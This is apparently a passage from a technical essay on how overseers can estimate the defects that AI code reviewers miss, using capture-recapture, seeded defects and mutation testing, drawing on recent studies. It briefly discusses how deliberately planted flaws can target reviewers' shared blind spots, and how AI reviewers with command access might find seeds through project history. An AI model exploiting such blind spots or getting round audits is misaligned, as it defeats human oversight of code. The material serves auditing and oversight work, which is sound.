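When σ is above zero, this grows so quickly as p approaches zero that the total number of findings is infinite. A single run still reports a finite number, because it reports each finding only with chance p. The fitted σ was 0.26 for Muse Spark and 0.29 for Luna, and the test of fit did not reject the process for either (p-values 0.36 and 0.064). Luna's ten runs produced 7,472 different findings. With the fitted values, a hundred runs would produce about 16,700, and the total would keep rising with more runs.

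A program of fixed size can't contain infinitely many defects. If it contains U defects and the runs have produced K different findings, with K larger than U, then at least a fraction 1 − U/K of those findings must be false. On this model K grows without limit, so an overseer who keeps running the same reviewer will eventually have mostly false findings. The good fit doesn't prove that the pool is infinite, since a finite pool with a long enough tail of rare findings would look the same over ten runs. In both cases, the runs don't converge on a total.

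### A second run or a second model

Defects that are easy for one AI model to find are largely easy for other models too, so a different model is a less independent reviewer than it might seem. Paina and colleagues sorted the maintainers' defects by how many of nine Luna runs had found them. Another model found a defect 5% of the time when none of the nine runs had found it, and 87% of the time when all nine had. If the other models had picked defects at random within each type, the rate would have been between 12% and 17% in every group.

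*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability detection, directly compares repetition with variety. The researchers had ten inexpensive models look for 95 publicly listed vulnerabilities in eight projects. Each model made four runs with a generated briefing about the code and four without. The researchers told the models which files to examine (between one and seven), which made the task much easier than searching a whole project.

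On average, one run found 68% of what the same model found in four. Four runs of the strongest model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, while one run from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, only three more. Twelve runs shared among three cheap models found 70 and cost $66, compared with $128 for the four runs of the strongest model. Repeated runs also resembled each other more than independent draws would, even after accounting for the model's strength and the vulnerability's difficulty.

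The extremes matter more for estimation. With the briefing, every model found 21 of the vulnerabilities in at least one of its runs, and 11 went undetected in all 40 runs. Nine of those 11 were in projects written in C. This mixture of easy and nearly impossible defects makes overlap estimates too low. The benchmark probably understates the problem, because AISLE's own AI system had discovered all 95 vulnerabilities, so the set excludes any that AI had never found. However, the ten models were all small or cheap, and stronger models might have found some of the 11.

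Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran 900 review sessions on ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then inserted five errors into each, for a total of 150. In one comparison, Claude found 56 of the errors in fresh sessions, and GPT-5.4, with the same instructions, found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102, instead of 150. Together they found 85 different errors, so the estimate implies that about 17 remain, when the actual number is 65.

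Two Claude reviews together found only 64 errors, compared with 85 for the mixed pair. They would also have given a lower estimate, between 71 and 77 depending on which of Claude's later runs was the second review. Sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of the errors that either had found, and sessions with different models shared 37–46%. Using a different model for the second review therefore improved the estimate, but it still wasn't good. The improvement may not have come from the difference between the models, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Song's results also depend on a program that matched reports to errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked its output by hand. Most of the material was in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct reports.

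Work outside code review suggests that better models won't automatically make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because models that choose the same wrong answers may not overlook the same defects.

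### An illustration from one team's reviews

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) describes a software team that, from April to June 2026, had two to four models from different companies review its code separately. A person then reconciled the reports. The 18 reviews in the analysis contained 154 confirmed defects, of which 87 were found by only one model, 43 by two, 10 by three and 14 by four.

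Chao's estimator gives:

N̂ = 154 + 87² / (2 × 43) = 154 + 88 = 242

The correction for a small number of reviewers, (k − 1)/k, reduces this estimate to 220 if k is four and to 198 if k is two. The data suggest a total of roughly 200 to 240 defects, including 44 to 88 that every model missed.

This is only an illustration, because it pools 18 reviews by different combinations of models. Three reviewers can't find the same defect in code that only two reviewed, so the pooled counts don't fit any single value of k. A Claude model also helped draft the list of confirmed defects, and other Claude sessions were among the reviewers.

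The calculation suggests that the recall figures may be too high. Stone reports that GPT-5.5 found 59.5% of the confirmed defects in the code it reviewed, but the confirmed defects exclude any that every model missed. If the total were 198 to 242, and the missing defects were spread evenly, that recall would fall to between 38% and 46%. Stone acknowledges this weakness and notes that severe defects sometimes got past several rounds of multi-model review.

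### False reports and bad matching

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, but false reports usually make it too high, because they lengthen each reviewer's list and seldom appear on both. If 80% of A's reports and 80% of B's are real, and no false report appears on both lists, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 / (0.8 × 0.8), so an estimate that should be 30 comes out at about 47.

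Biologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples, because a misread sample creates a "ghost", an animal that nobody ever catches again. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, show the exact size of the effect when one list is complete. They wanted to know which parts of the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis use which others. The compiled files provided a complete list of these uses, and a text search provided a partial list with some errors. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate then equals the true number of uses divided by the share of the search's results that are correct. A search that was 81.8% correct gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number, and one that was 87.4% correct gave 1.14 times. The number of real uses that the search missed did not affect the estimate.

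When AI reviewers are run repeatedly, many of their findings appear only once. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small web applications and compared the findings with those of Snyk's own commercial scanner. Of the 158 findings that agreed with the scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not, 80 appeared in only one run and 24 in exactly two. For the unmatched findings alone, Chao's estimator would predict more than a hundred others not yet reported (80² / 48 = 133, or 107 with the correction for five runs).

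Some of those unmatched findings were real. In one application, all 25 runs reported a database vulnerability that the scanner had apparently missed. In another, all 25 reported a similar vulnerability in a function that only prints the database command and never executes it. That report was false, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a defect exists. Tal and colleagues treated two unmatched reports as the same only if they named the same file and line. If a model reported one problem at line 40 in one run and at line 42 in the next, the problem would have counted as two singletons.

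Chao's estimator depends on singletons, so if an overseer discards them all as noise, the estimator predicts that no defects remain. The singletons include both the false reports and the real defects that are hardest to find, so somebody has to check them individually. In Stone's data, more than half of the confirmed defects were singletons.

Matching reports can cost more than producing them. To merge the findings from Luna's ten runs, Paina and colleagues had a model judge 180,287 pairs, which reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472 and cost $1,007. The runs cost about $15 each. On a test set with 67 true matches, the judge found 65 or 66 of them and made at most one false match. Missed matches raise the estimate, as in the earlier example with A and B, while false matches add overlap and lower it. Paina and colleagues also merged findings in chains, so two different defects could be counted as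 one if a third report resembled both.

### Intervals that give no warning

A confidence interval does not necessarily widen when the method's assumptions fail. Theodoro (2026) tested this on a related problem in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. Several logs record an AI agent's actions, and each log loses some entries. Capture-recapture can estimate how many actions are missing from every log by treating the logs as reviewers and the actions as defects.

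Theodoro started with complete records of agents' actions, deleted some entries, and used the rest to calculate 95% intervals for the true number of actions. When the logs lost entries independently and the remaining entries could be matched exactly, about 95% of the intervals contained the true number. Theodoro then made two of the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the third record could not capture, which is equivalent to a defect being hard for every reviewer to find.

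| Extra loss of actions invisible to the third record | Intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|
| none | 95% |
| one tenth | 65% |
| one fifth | 19% |
| four fifths | 91% |

With an extra loss of one fifth, four out of five intervals were wrong but barely wider than before. Only much larger losses widened the intervals enough to reveal a problem. At an extra loss of four fifths, the average width had grown from 39 actions to 1,903, so the intervals were usually right but too wide to be useful.

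Other failures were just as easy to miss. When Theodoro matched entries by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier, coverage in one of the two test environments fell from 95% to 40%, because two different actions with the same effect looked like one action recorded in two logs. Defect reports rarely include identifiers, so code reviewers' findings have to be matched in a similar way, by location and description.

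In a live test, Theodoro shut down and restarted parts of real logging software so that it lost records. The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Besides two event logs, the estimate used a different kind of evidence, a record of the state in which the agent had left the system. With the event logs alone, which failed in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in only ten of the 277 runs. These figures exclude another 23 runs that had technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is not enough to establish Theodoro's target success rate of 90%.

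Theodoro concludes that the conditions for a reliable estimate are properties of the system that produces the logs, and that an auditor has to check them by examining its design. For code review, the auditor has to find out which models took part, what each one could see, who matched the reports and who confirmed them, even if the estimate has a narrow interval.

### Where the method is most useful

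Capture-recapture with AI reviewers is easiest to justify when the reviewers work in different ways. A model that reads the source, a tool that runs the program on millions of generated inputs, and a group of customers who use it every day are less likely to share blind spots than three models that all read the source. In the PROBE data, maintainers found many defects that the models had missed, partly because some defects show up only in use.

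Giving one model several roles is an easier way to vary the reviewers than using several models. In a small additional study, Song had three models audit two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. The findings from different roles overlapped by 23% on average, and those from different models by 15%, though nobody checked whether the findings were real. Theodoro mentions a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima, *VSAT*, which applies capture-recapture to AI security audits of web applications and treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate catch. Dividing the work between lenses raises the estimate, while the underlying model's blind spots lower it. The two errors might cancel out, but we can't tell from the lists of findings whether they do.

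An overseer can also state a range for the odds ratio Γ instead of assuming independence. For reviewers A and B, a range from 1 to 2 gives five to ten missed defects, or 30 to 35 in total. In Theodoro's live test, an interval that assumed independence contained the true number in 250 of the 277 runs, and one that allowed Γ to reach 1.5 contained it in 271 but was two thirds wider. Theodoro tried these limits after seeing the results, so they are not a recommendation for other data. In Song's comparison of Claude and GPT-5.4, Γ would have had to be 3.7 to account for all 65 missed errors, and a limit of 2 would have put the total at 120 instead of 150. A sensible limit has to come from similar code whose defects are known. Even then, it covers only accidental defects, because an author who plants a flaw can choose one that these reviewers tend to miss.

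The estimate is most defensible as a lower bound. If people have confirmed every report and carefully matched reports of the same defect, and the reviewers had the same task, the usual errors all push the estimate down. If the reviewers have found 25 defects, an estimate of 30 is then a good reason to keep looking. Reviewers who share a large blind spot would still produce an estimate of 26, so an estimate that low is not a good reason to stop.

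## Planting known defects to measure what reviewers miss

An overseer who relies on the overlap between reviewers' findings learns little about the defects they all tend to miss. Seeding directly measures recall, the share of defects that reviewers find. An auditor inserts defects at known places (seeded defects, or seeds), gives the code to reviewers who don't know those places, and counts how many seeds they find. Radar stations once did something similar, adding artificial aircraft to operators' screens to keep the operators alert and to estimate how many real aircraft they missed.

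### Mills's estimate

Harlan Mills's method needs only three counts. Suppose an auditor inserts S = 40 seeds, and the reviewers find s = 30 of them along with n = 45 native defects (those that were already in the program). The reviewers found three quarters of the seeds. If they also found three quarters of the N native defects, then:

n / N = s / S, so N̂ = n × S / s = 45 × 40 / 30 = 60

That leaves 15 native defects unfound. The arithmetic is the same as in the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

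A recall based on 40 seeds is uncertain. A standard 95% interval for 30 successes in 40 trials, the Wilson interval, runs from 60% to 86%. Dividing 45 by each end gives a total of 52 to 75 native defects, so seven to 30 remain. More seeds narrow the range, but slowly:

| Seeds inserted | Seeds found | 95% interval for recall | Native defects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53–89% | 6–40 |
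| 40 | 30 | 60–86% | 7–30 |
| 80 | 60 | 65–83% | 9–25 |
| 160 | 120 | 68–81% | 11–21 |

Even these ranges are slightly too narrow, because they allow for luck in finding the seeds but not in finding the native defects. Reviewers with a recall of 75% could easily find 40 or 50 out of 60 native defects. A standard comparison of two proportions allows for luck in both, and with 40 seeds it gives a range of 5 to 34 remaining defects.

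### Confidence in a claim of "at most k defects"

Mills also proposed a test for claims such as "this program has at most k native defects". The auditor inserts S seeds and continues testing until every seed has turned up. If more than k native defects turn up along the way, the claim is false. Otherwise, the confidence in the claim is:

C = S / (S + k + 1)

The formula assumes that the program has k + 1 native defects, one more than the claim allows, because that is the hardest case in which to expose a false claim. Testing stops once the last seed is found. If the S + k + 1 defects turn up in random order, testing therefore fails to expose the claim only when the last defect in that order is native. The chance of that is (k + 1) / (S + k + 1), and C is the chance that testing does expose the claim.

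Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, calculates that ten seeds give 91% confidence in a claim of no defects, and 49 seeds give 98%. A claim of at most five defects needs 114 seeds for 95% confidence. Pfleeger writes the denominator as S − k + 1, where S is the number of seeds and k is the maximum number of defects claimed, but the minus sign should be a plus. The error makes no difference when k is zero, but with ten seeds and a claim of at most four defects it would give a confidence of 143% instead of the correct 67%.

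C is the probability that the test would have exposed a false claim. Pfleeger also mistakenly treats it as the probability that the program has no defects. Suppose that of 110 programs, 99 have exactly one defect and 11 have none. With ten seeds, a program with one defect passes the test one time in 11, so about nine of the 99 pass, along with the 11 that have no defects. A program that passes therefore has only a 55% chance of having no defects, even though C is 91%.

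The test also requires reviewers to find every seed, which is unrealistic for most reviewers. Pfleeger describes an extension for tests that stop before all the seeds are found. The confidence in a claim of no defects is then the number of seeds found divided by S + 1, so finding 30 of 40 seeds and no native defects gives 73% confidence.

The formula is most fragile in assuming that every defect is equally easy to find. Suppose that, in any given hour of testing, the one native defect is only w times as likely to turn up as each remaining seed. The chance of finding it before the last seed is:

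1 − (1/(1 + w)) × (2/(2 + w)) × … × (S/(S + w))

When w is 1, this is Mills's formula with k = 0. When w is 0.1, the chance falls from 91% to 25% with ten seeds, and from 98% to 36% with 49 seeds. Adding seeds hardly helps if they are much easier to find than the defect that matters.

### Whether seeds are as hard to find as real defects

Mills's estimate of the total depends on the same assumption. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, a report for the US Navy, calls this assumption the method's biggest drawback and considers it impossible to check, especially late in development, when the easy errors are gone and the remaining ones are very subtle. If the reviewers in the example found 75% of the seeds but only 50% of the native defects, the program had 90 native defects, and 45 remain instead of 15.

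Small artificial changes are the easiest seeds to produce, but they seem to be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs written as code. They missed 28 of 504 real defects from AI-written code (94.4% recall) but only nine of 504 mutants of the same designs (98.2% recall), which had changes such as a swapped operator. An auditor who measured recall with the mutants would therefore estimate that the reviewers had missed fewer than a third as many real defects as they actually had. The models also rejected about 22% of the correct designs.

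AI models can write subtler defects to plant, though the quality varies. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates AI-inserted defects in machine-learning code for realism on a scale of one to five. The lowest-rated are overt sabotage with invented comments to justify it, while the highest-rated resemble honest mistakes, such as outputting sorting positions instead of ranks. A model may also insert something trivial or leave the program unchanged. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) designed their method in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* to avoid these two common pitfalls.

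Reversing real fixes appears to work better than telling a model to insert a defect. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), people preferred defects modelled on reversed fixes, and AI models found them harder to repair. *WitnessGym* (2026) reports that 700 inserted defects closely resembled 700 historical ones in blind comparisons by two AI judges. But the judges saw only the changed code. A reviewer has to find the faulty lines among thousands of others, so two defects that look equally realistic in isolation may differ in how hard they are to find.

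Human engineers, by contrast, tend to insert defects in the parts of a design they know best, where most of the existing checks are, according to *BugGen* (2025). This bias would make measured recall too high.

Real past defects are the most realistic option, but an AI reviewer may have seen the fixes during training. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the descriptions of past problems in Django, a web framework. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the descriptions. When Opus reviewed faulty patches (proposed changes) for these problems, it accepted 71% of them in reviews that seemed to rely on memory and 46% in the others. The reviews that seemed to rely on memory may have involved harder patches, so it's unclear whether memory raises or lowers the share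 of defects a reviewer catches.

### How AI reviewers perform on known defects

Recent benchmarks test AI reviewers on defects the researchers already know about, whether or not anyone planted them. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python functions and discarded those that failed a visible set of tests. A larger, hidden set of tests then identified 110 of the remaining functions as defective, while the other 910 appeared correct. GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company, reviewed all the defective functions and 150 of the others.

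One run found 10.7% of the defective functions, and eight runs together found 30.0%. The eighth run still added 1.9 percentage points, so recall had not levelled off. By then, the reviewer had also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 55 wrong and 35 correct patches for Django, with tools for running the code. The main results are:

| Reviewer | Defective code flagged | Correct code flagged |
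|---|---|---|
| Dong: GPT-5.6 Terra, eight runs | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Dong: GPT-6 Astra, four runs | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Dong: three model families, 20 runs together | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Shen and colleagues: Opus 5.5, low effort | 33% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues: Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues: Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 51% | 9% |
| Shen and colleagues: Haiku 5.5, high effort | 49% | 11% |

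The two studies used different code and defined defects differently, so their recall figures can't be used to rank the models. In both, the defective code had already passed one set of tests, so recall on all the defects a model writes would probably be higher.

The right-hand column matters more than it might seem, because most code is correct. If GPT-5.6 Terra had reviewed all 1,020 functions at these rates, it would have flagged 33 defective ones and about 146 correct ones. In general, if a share d of the code is defective, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that fall on correct code is:

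f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + rd)

For a different set of reviewers, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) puts the share of flags that are false at 34.7% if a tenth of the functions are defective and 12.1% if three tenths are. To work out how many flags will be false, an overseer therefore needs to know how common defects are as well as the reviewer's error rates.

A reviewer's instructions can considerably change both recall and the false positive rate. In Dong's study, adding one sentence that told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised recall by 30.9 percentage points and the false positive rate by 20.7 points. On scientific code, when Dong described the task as one step of a calculation instead of the whole problem, the false positive rate fell from 68.7% to 36.0% and recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. An auditor therefore has to measure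 recall with the same instructions, tools and number of runs that the real review will use.

Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes, because the reviewer may have had no way to know that the code was wrong. In Dong's study, runs by the first three model families failed to flag 57 defective functions. For 44 of these, two AI raters judged that the written specification didn't settle what the hidden tests required. In the study by Shen and colleagues, an AI rater concluded that 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed tests of behaviour that the problem description may not have required. No human checked either set of ratings.

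Code assumed to be correct can be faulty too. In another of Dong's experiments, the reviewer flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports of scientific results, and eight of those flags identified real faults introduced in constructing the experiment. If Dong had counted all 12 flags as false positives instead of reading each one, the false-positive rate would have looked three times as high.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 real pull requests, each with one known historical defect. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Those models are well behind current ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would greatly overestimate its recall.

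Pereira and colleagues could not measure a false-positive rate, because comments about other problems might well be correct. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) distinguishes the share of reports that are false, which can be measured by checking only the reports, from the false-positive rate, which requires a set of items known to be correct. Lists of historical defects can't supply such a set because they are incomplete. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers of the PROBE projects will eventually fix two to four times as many of the original defects as they had fixed when the study ended. A reviewer that reported exactly the defects that will eventually be fixed would appear to be wrong in 53% to 74% of its reports if judged against the fixes made by the end of the study.

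### Repeated runs are not extra seeds

AI reviewers make it easy to test a few planted defects many times, but this provides much less information than testing many defects. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) compared review methods on eight pieces of code, each with one planted defect, and ran every method three times on each piece. One two-pass method found the defect in 22 of 24 reviews, compared with 14 for a single pass. Another found it in 18, compared with nine for an outside tool. Treating the 24 reviews as independent gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.019 for these comparisons, both below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

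The reviews were not independent, because a method that found a defect once usually found it every time. In 21 of 32 combinations of method and code, the three runs either all succeeded or all failed. When Kwon treated the eight pieces of code as the units of evidence, the p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109, and neither result was significant. The first p-value is 0.0625 because the two-pass method did better on five pieces and tied on three, and five fair coins all land the same way up one time in 16.

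Kwon's false-positive rates were too low to distinguish the methods. None of 178 reports from one two-pass method was wrong, and one of 94 from the outside tool was. If a reviewer sees ten seeded defects four times each, a 95% interval that treats them as 40 separate defects will be too narrow. Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, but Kwon estimates that a reliable comparison would need 12 to 25 pieces of code.

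### Too many seeds in one file

Adding seeds to a file can also change the recall that the auditor is trying to measure. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a model insert one, three, five or nine security flaws into long source files and asked other models to list every type of flaw in each file. The best overall was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, with these results:

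| Flaws per file | Recall in C | Recall in Python |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 50.6% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 59.4% |

In C, almost every flaw type the model listed had been inserted, so its main problem was missing flaws, not raising false alarms. It found more flaws in files that contained more, but only about four out of nine, as if it stopped after a few. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues call this "count bias" in *MultiVulnBench* and report it in all five models they tested. Python is an exception in the table, and the models are old, so the size of the effect in current reviewers is uncertain. Some of the fall in recall could also come from flaws that were not inserted properly, since the inserting model had to add all nine at once.

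Mills's estimate, n × S / s, still works under count bias if seeds and native defects share a file and become equally hard to find, although the review finds fewer native defects than it would have without the seeds. The estimate is far too high if the auditor measures recall on heavily seeded code and applies it to a separate review of the original code. Suppose 100 C files have one native defect each and a reviewer finds 94 of them. An auditor who had measured 46.4% recall with nine seeds per file would divide 94 by 0.464 and estimate about 203 defects.

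### A practical design

The number of seeds should depend on how many the reviewer is likely to find. Farr repeats advice to recover more than 20, to keep the estimate close to unbiased. That takes about 27 seeds if the reviewer finds 75% of them, but about 67 if the reviewer finds 30%. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gives an example that relies on fewer recovered seeds. The program has about 150 errors, including 45 seeds, and the reviewer is meant to find about 45 errors, of which about 13 are expected to be seeds. The standard error is then about 20% of the total, or 30 errors. Because the auditor knows the number of seeds exactly, all of that uncertainty is in the estimate of the 105 native errors.

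To avoid crowding, an auditor could spread 60 seeds evenly over ten disposable copies of the code, with no more than one in any file. Each copy should also contain some harmless edits of similar size, which prevent the reviewer from treating every unusual edit as a defect and let the auditor measure false positives. Somebody then has to read every flag on a harmless edit, in case the edit does contain a defect. One run per copy measures the recall of a single run, so if the real review will combine four runs, the auditor needs to do four runs on each copy.

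The team can base the seeds on defects recorded in similar past projects, if it has any, as Pfleeger suggests, and add new ones for kinds of mistake that the records lack. The auditor should choose locations at random, including in code that nobody on the team knows well. Each seed should break a written requirement, so that the reviewer has a fair chance of recognising it, and should come with a test that passes on the original code and fails on the seeded copy. Somebody also needs to write seeds that are deliberately hidden if the audit is to measure recall on flaws that an author has tried to hide, because seeds that imitate accidents only measure recall on accidents.

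The 1977 report also describes estimating separately by difficulty, which can make a large difference. In the earlier example, suppose 30 of the 40 seeds were easy and the reviewers found 27, while ten were hard and they found three. If 36 of the 45 native defects they found were easy and nine were hard, the separate estimates are:

36 × 30 / 27 + 9 × 10 / 3 = 40 + 30 = 70

This leaves 25 native defects undetected instead of 15. The pooled estimate was too low because easy defects made up three quarters of the seeds but only four sevenths of the native defects. Ten hard seeds are too few for a precise estimate, so an auditor who expects mostly hard defects should plant mostly hard seeds.

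Hiding the seeds takes more care with AI reviewers, which can often run commands and search the project's history. The auditor should remove that history from the seeded copies, give the edited files ordinary dates, and prevent the reviewer from accessing the original code, the list of seeds and their tests. Shen and colleagues ran their reviewers in sealed containers without internet access so that the reviewers couldn't look up the official fixes.

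After the review, the team should repair the native defects in the original code and delete the seeded copies. No change should go directly from a seeded copy into the product. As a last check, the auditor can run every seed's test on the version about to ship. If a test fails, its seed may have got into the product, and the team should hold the release until it knows why.

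## Mutation testing as a measure of the tests

Seeding takes a lot of human time. Measuring a set of automated tests by mutation testing takes much less, because a computer can make thousands of mutants (copies of the program with one small change each) and run the tests on every one.

### How it works on a five-line function

A library charges two euros for each day a book is late, but never more than the price of the book:

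```python
def late_fee(days, price):
    fee = 2 * days
    if fee > price:
        fee = price
    return fee
```

The programmer has written two tests, which check that the fee for a book that costs 30 euros is 4 euros after 2 days and 30 euros after 40 days. The function passes both. Together the tests run every line and try both outcomes of the `if`, so they have 100% line coverage and 100% branch coverage.

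A mutation tool makes its changes from a fixed list of mutation operators, such as replacing an arithmetic symbol, changing a constant, altering a condition or deleting a statement. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Six possible mutants of the function give these results:

| Change | Fee after 2 days (should be 4) | Fee after 40 days (should be 30) | Result |
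|---|---|---|---|
| `2 * days` becomes `2 + days` | 4 | 30 | survives |
| `2 * days` becomes `0 * days` | 0 | 0 | killed |
| `fee > price` becomes `fee < price` | 30 | 80 | killed |
| `fee > price` becomes `True` | 30 | 30 | killed |
| `fee = price` deleted | 4 | 80 | killed |
| `fee > price` becomes `fee >= price` | 4 | 30 | survives |

The mutant with `2 + days` survives because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, and after 40 days both versions reach the price limit. A test for a book that is 3 days late would kill it, since the mutant charges 5 euros instead of 6.

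No test can kill the mutant with `>=`. It behaves differently only when the fee equals the price, and then it replaces the fee with the same number. This is an equivalent mutant, one that looks different from the original but always does the same thing. Testers leave equivalent mutants out of the mutation score:

mutation score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 4 / (6 − 1) = 80%

With the extra test the score rises to 100%.

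Identifying equivalent mutants is the tedious part, because no algorithm can recognise all of them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. If 10% are equivalent and nobody removes them, even a perfect set of tests will score only 90%.

A high mutation score is still much harder to reach than high coverage. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model's tests for one small function had 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants. For a function that checks dates, models tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month. They often skipped the first of the month, so a mutant that wrongly rejected it survived.

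Newer models do better. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026), ten model configurations wrote tests for 100 Python classes. The tests that ran properly killed 90.2% to 96.2% of mutants, depending on the configuration, while tests written by people killed 88.3%. These results suggest that a score above 90% is now ordinary for AI-written tests. They don't show that the models write better tests than people, because the human and AI tests ran on different subsets of the classes.

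Tests can also get a perfect score when the code has an obvious defect. Like the bank's withdrawal function, `late_fee` has no check for negative numbers, so −5 days gives a fee of −10 euros. A mutation tool can only alter existing code, so it can't add the missing check.

### Whether mutants stand in for real defects

Mutation testing rests on two hypotheses. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code that a few small changes would fix. The coupling effect is that tests that detect all simple defects will also detect most complicated ones. If both hold, small artificial changes are a reasonable substitute for real mistakes.

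*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked the coupling effect on 357 real defects that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each defect, the researchers compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If adding that test killed more mutants, they counted the defect as coupled to those mutants.

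By this standard, 73% of the defects were coupled to at least one mutant, but the coupling was often weak. When the added test did not increase code coverage, it killed only two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed no additional ones.

Better mutation operators could have represented some of the other defects, but the researchers saw no suitable operator for 63 of the 357. In 37 of those 63, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm or an incomplete one. Another program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which can fail because a computer sometimes stores a non-zero product as zero.

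Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores detected more real defects, even after controlling for coverage. But they did not control for the number of tests, and a larger suite usually kills more mutants and finds more defects because it contains more tests.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) used 299 real defects in C and Java programs to separate the effect of mutation score from that of test suite size. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and defect detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

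Test suites with high mutation scores were still often better at detecting defects. For each defect, Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of suites with randomly chosen suites of the same size. The top-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect the defect for 138 of the 231 Java defects and 59 of the 68 C defects. In those cases, their chance of detecting it was higher by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

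The explanation seems to be that only a few mutants closely match the defects. Half of the defects had at least one mutant that the tests detected in almost the same circumstances as the defect. But such mutants were less than 1% of the total, and a mutation score weights all mutants equally.

### A replication with AI-written tests

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this work with tests written by 11 AI models. They used 318 Java methods (functions belonging to a larger unit of code) that had each once contained a real defect. Some models could run with or without extended reasoning, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration wrote one set of tests from the corrected version of every method and another from the defective version, producing 101,123 tests in total.

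For tests written from the corrected code, Zhao and colleagues counted a defect as detected if at least one test passed on the corrected method and failed on the defective one. They then calculated correlations in several ways. To control for size, they randomly selected three, five or ten tests from each suite. The table shows how strongly two measures of the tests were correlated with the share of defects detected:

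| Comparison | Mutation score | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of suites from all models | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Between configurations, all tests | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Between configurations, 3 tests per suite | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Between configurations, 5 tests per suite | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Between configurations, 10 tests per suite | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Controlling for suite size mattered much less than in the study by Papadakis and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to how the suites were built. Papadakis and colleagues drew tests from one large pool for a whole project, so larger suites automatically reached more of the code. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, a model wrote each suite for a single method and determined how many tests the method needed. The number of tests had almost no correlation with the mutation score (0.03).

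The strong correlations make mutation scores useful for choosing a model to write tests, although the correlations come from only 13 data points and the models tested are well behind current ones. Branch coverage ranked the configurations about as well and takes much less computation to measure.

An overseer usually needs to know whether one model's tests are good enough for one particular program. Within a single model, mutation score correlated weakly with defect detection for all 13 configurations. A suite that scores 95% may therefore be little better at finding defects than one from the same model that scores 85%.

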